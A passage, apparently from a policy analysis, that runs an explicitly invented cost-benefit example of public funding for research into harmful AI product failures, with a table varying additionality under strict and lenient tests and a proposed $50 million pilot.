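The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that such failures do $5 billion of harm a year in the United States, and that research findings stay useful for three years before new models make them obsolete. Over those three years, the failures would do $15 billion of harm. If each $500 million of added research prevents a tenth of that harm, or $1.5 billion, then each $1 of added research produces $3 of benefits.

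| Additionality | Value of added research | Net benefit, strict test | Net benefit, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 0.4 | $1.2 billion | −$0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.2 | $0.6 billion | −$0.7 billion | $0.1 billion |

Under the strict test, the scheme passes at an additionality of 0.5 and fails at 0.4. Even at 0.5, it would fail if the research prevented 8% of the harm rather than 10%, and raising the extra cost of public funds from 0.3 to 0.5 would eliminate the gain. The scheme passes the lenient test, which counts the owners' gains, in all three rows.

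Additionality is also likely to be lower for this kind of research, because developers have commercial reasons to do it. If they would have done 80% of the work anyway, the government would pay $1 billion for $200 million of additional research.

Ordinary harms do make it easier for a government to learn from its spending, because officials can count deleted files, insurance claims and complaints about medical advice before and after the research. They could start with $50 million, compare products that use the new methods with products that don't, and stop if the harm hasn't fallen.
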